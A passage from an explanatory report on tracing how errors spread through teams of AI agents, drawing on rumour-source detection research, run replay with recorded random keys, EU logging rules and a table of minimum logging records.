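where $N$ is the number of people reached and $T_u^v$ is the number who would have heard the rumour through $u$, including $u$, if $v$ had started it. For five people in a line, the numbers of orders are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The best guess is the person in the middle, who is the source with probability 6/16, or 37.5%. For 101 people in a line, the middle person is still the best guess, but the probability is only about 8%.

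Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, calculated the probability of finding the source as the rumour keeps spreading through larger networks without loops:

| Network | Probability of naming the source |
|---|---|
| A line, where everyone has two neighbours | Approaches 0 |
| Everyone has three neighbours | Approaches 25% |
| Everyone has very many neighbours | Approaches $1-\ln 2$, or about 30.7% |
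| Branches of similar size that widen slowly with distance | Approaches 100% |

In the first three networks, no other method can do better with the same information. *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (2013) found the same range in simulations where the rumour reached 1,000 people, from almost zero on a line to 30.7% when each person had more than 50 neighbours. In the last network, the rumour spreads evenly enough in all directions that the source stays near the centre.

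A wrong guess is often close to the source. When each person has three neighbours, Shah and Zaman's formula gives a 69% chance that the guess is one of the first three people to know the rumour, and an 89% chance that it is one of the first five.

These percentages don't apply directly to teams of agents, which often communicate in loops and reword messages. But the model shows how little an investigator may learn from the team's layout and a list of the agents that hold a false claim. If the log also records who passed the claim to whom, the investigator can follow the senders back to the source. A reliable record of when each agent first held the claim also identifies the source, because the source held it first. If the log leaves out documents, the first agent to read a false document will look like the source.

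*Information Source Finding in Networks* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2020) shows that asking who passed on a rumour helps find its source even if the answers are unreliable. An investigator asks people whether they started the rumour and, if not, which neighbour told them. With enough questions, the chance of finding the source can be as high as desired. In a simulation on a Facebook network, people answered the first question truthfully 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The investigator needed about 600 questions to reach 90% accuracy when choosing each person based on earlier answers, and more than 4,000 when choosing everyone in advance.

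An agent's citation is like an unreliable answer to the question "Who told you this?" Choi and colleagues assume that errors in repeated answers are independent, but an agent may miscite the same source every time. Message identifiers recorded by software avoid this problem.

A partial log can be enough to trace an error if it covers the right agents. Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli (2012), in *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks*, assume that a few observers record when information reached them and from which neighbour. In simulated networks of 100 nodes, finding the source 90% of the time required between 4 and 49 observers, depending on the network and where the observers were placed. Observers at the best-connected nodes were more useful than randomly placed ones. For a team of agents, this suggests logging the coordinator in detail first. The method also needs a map of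 the network and its usual delays, and agents' response times may vary too much for those delays to be useful.

### Replaying a run without its original randomness

Even a complete record of the messages may not be enough to test a path, because a rerun also changes the random choices made after the altered step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with an artificial run. The first step has no effect on the outcome. The second retrieves a value of 0 or 1, and a later step copies that value correctly 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the copy. In the original run both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

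Redrawing either of the first two steps with new randomness lowers the expected outcome to 0.5, so we can't tell them apart even with unlimited reruns. Shah's method had the same problem with the planner and the retriever. If the log lets us reuse the original random numbers, redrawing the irrelevant step doesn't change the outcome, while redrawing the retrieval still lowers the expected outcome to 0.5.

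A step with zero average effect may still have been relevant. In 10% of the original runs, the later step reverses the retrieved value. The average is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, because the retrieval's two effects cancel out. An engineer has to change the retrieval while holding the later step's output fixed to reveal them.

Mahale therefore recommends deriving each random choice from a recorded key that depends only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition. This takes almost no effort while a system is being designed, but nobody can add the keys to an old log. The log should also identify the hardware and software that ran the model, because fixed settings don't guarantee the same answer. Mahale cites a test in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times with the least random setting, produced 80 different answers because the load on the server affected the calculations.

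No provider has tried to meet this specification, and EU law doesn't yet require even ordinary logs for many of the systems concerned. According to Mahale, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's logging duty in July 2026, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. But people affected by decisions made with these systems have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, so for more than a year they can ask for one before the Act requires the records that could support it.

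### The minimum record for each question

The table lists the smallest record the evidence supports for each question. "Experiment" means researchers hid fields and measured the effect. These tests show that the fields help, but not that they are enough to trace every failure.

| Question | Minimum record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run fail? | The final result and a check of it against the task | Experiment: Zhu and Pu, with generated faults that a built-in check could detect |
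| Which agent was at fault? | Each step's output and agent, the agents' instructions and their exact inputs | Experiment: Chen and colleagues |
| At which step did the error begin? | All of the above, the content of each decision, and the source or tool result needed to check it | Experiment: Chen and colleagues for inputs and metadata, Zhu and Pu for decisions and provenance |
| Which path carried the error? | All of the above, an identifier for every message or file version a step received, and a saved state from which to rerun steps | Argument: Mahale, and the rumour results by analogy |
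| Which step or junction amplified it? | All of the above, a comparison run without the error from the same state and random choices, and a chosen measure of size, reach or confidence | Argument: Mahale for the rerun, and the definition of amplification for the measure |
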